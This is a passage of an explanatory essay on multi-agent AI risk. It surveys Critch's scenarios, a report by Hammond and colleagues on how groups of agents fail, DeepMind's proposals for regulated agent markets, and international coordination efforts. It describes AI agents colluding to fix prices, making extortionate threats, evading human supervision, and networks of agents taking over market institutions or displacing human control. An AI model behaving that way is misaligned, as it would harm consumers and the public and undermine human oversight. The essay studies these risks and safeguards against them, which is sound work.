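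- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by fixing prices.

Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES, among other works, for the claim that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict between principals. They call the scenarios in ARCHES and *TASRA* illuminating, but want more concrete, smaller-scale examples.

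In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of moving to the right and the other an Indian convention of moving to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Each specialised model followed a rule that works well where everyone shares it, so testing the models separately would not have revealed the problem.

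In the report, Hammond and colleagues also return to open-source games, listing mutual transparency as a way for agents to establish trust and citing Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz. They note that it has yet to find practical applications. They add that an agent able to make believable promises can also make believable threats. For example, a hacker who holds data for ransom can extort more if victims are sure of getting their data back once they pay.

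One of their cases is relevant to Critch's flash war scenario, in which a false alarm starts a nuclear conflict even when people supervise the machines. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. Human supervision adds little protection when the supervisors have almost no time and defer to the machine.

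#### Markets as a safeguard

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered how general intelligence might emerge from many limited agents. For instance, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone. A large enough network of such agents might match people at every kind of task without anyone having decided to build an AGI, and perhaps without anyone noticing at first.

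ARCHES had already included groups of machines in its definition of prepotent AI. But Tomašev and colleagues cite neither Critch nor Kulveit. They credit Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI as a collection of services, research on cooperative AI, and the report by Hammond and colleagues. Two of Tomašev's coauthors, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, contributed to that report, so Critch's work may have influenced them indirectly.

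In the production web, trade between machines pushes people out. Tomašev and colleagues think well-designed markets could instead make machines easier to govern, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can understand a machine's reasoning. They propose that agents trade in a controlled environment, with permanent records and automatic halts when activity becomes unstable. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, and some would have to leave a deposit that they would lose if they caused harm.

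Linking agents to owners helps reduce the diffusion of responsibility but doesn't settle who must pay when thousands of agents cause harm together. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They suggest borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a single legal person. They also suggest charging agents for the harm they impose on others.

Such a charge could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma between 100 intent-aligned companies described earlier. In that example, a company that went ahead left its owners 0.95 better off and everyone else worse off by a total of 99 × 0.05 = 4.95. A tax of 4.95 would turn the owners' gain of 0.95 into a loss of 4, so each company would hold back for its owners' sake. The authority setting the tax would have to know the size of the harm, which Tomašev and colleagues admit is often hard to estimate in advance.

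The authority would also need power over every company, or companies could move to countries with looser rules. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want countries to harmonise their standards. They also want buyers to pay more for agents with safety certificates, so that careful agents don't lose business to cheaper, careless ones. They warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, might take over the institutions that run the market.

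### Have rivals begun to coordinate?

All of these remedies require competitors to accept common limits. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading AI scientists in signing a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Critch and Russell saw this as a significant increase in coordinated concern. Rival developers thus publicly accepted the danger, but the statement doesn't commit any of them to a limit.

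Earlier that month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI systems and be able to withdraw a developer's licence. Such a law would bind every company at once, which could help the boards in Critch's 2021 example, who each want the others to stop but can't arrange it. But a company gives up little by supporting regulation in public, and a government would have to enforce the licensing system.

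The United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, warning that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and calling for international cooperation. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

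Shulman had expected a few powerful governments to bargain once they understood the danger, and the talks are a first step toward that. The nuclear agreement, if both countries kept to it, would rule out the version of Critch's flash war in which machines retaliate automatically, but not the version in which people act on a false alarm. Neither the talks nor the agreement yet shows that either country would give up an advantage, which is the harder test in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

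### Is competition displacing human control?

Hammond and colleagues reported in February 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were still relatively rare, but that people were already using them for tasks ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. These examples don't show that competition forced people to delegate the tasks or that people couldn't take them back.

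*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that workers will receive a falling share of income, though in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described the US share as stable. Other economic changes could also cause a fall. Income is also not the same as control, because people still own the companies and decide how to run them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

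Three known cases make parts of Critch's stories more believable, but none shows competition gradually removing people's ability to intervene. The flash crash shows that automated systems can together cause damage that none would have caused alone, but people regained control the same day. The operators in 2003 trusted a machine's judgement too much, but they did so under time pressure in a war, not because a commercial rival had automated first. The driving experiment involved no competition.

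Experts disagree about whether interactions between AI agents are a separate danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives these interactions their own risk category. One participant feared that people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents whose combined behaviour nobody intended. Another thought that such systems mainly make other risks worse, which fits the argument that competition and misalignment multiply each other's effects.

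### Critch's forecast of neglect

Critch predicted in 2021 that work on multi/multi delegation would remain neglected for another three to five years. He was right about most of that period. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues still called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and observed that the vast majority of safety research dealt with a single system. That December, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that the emergence of AGI from groups of agents had received far less attention than the idea of one powerful system. Researchers have a reason to describe their own subject as neglected, but both groups observed that other safety researchers focused more on single systems.

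The subject is harder to call neglected in 2026, now that it has a 44-author report, a research programme at Google DeepMind and its own category in a large expert study. But most of this attention has gone to identifying risks and designing safeguards. Hammond and colleagues classify how groups of agents can fail, and Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for the markets in which agents trade. Neither group offers a formal theory of many systems serving many principals at once, which Critch and Russell asked for in 2023.
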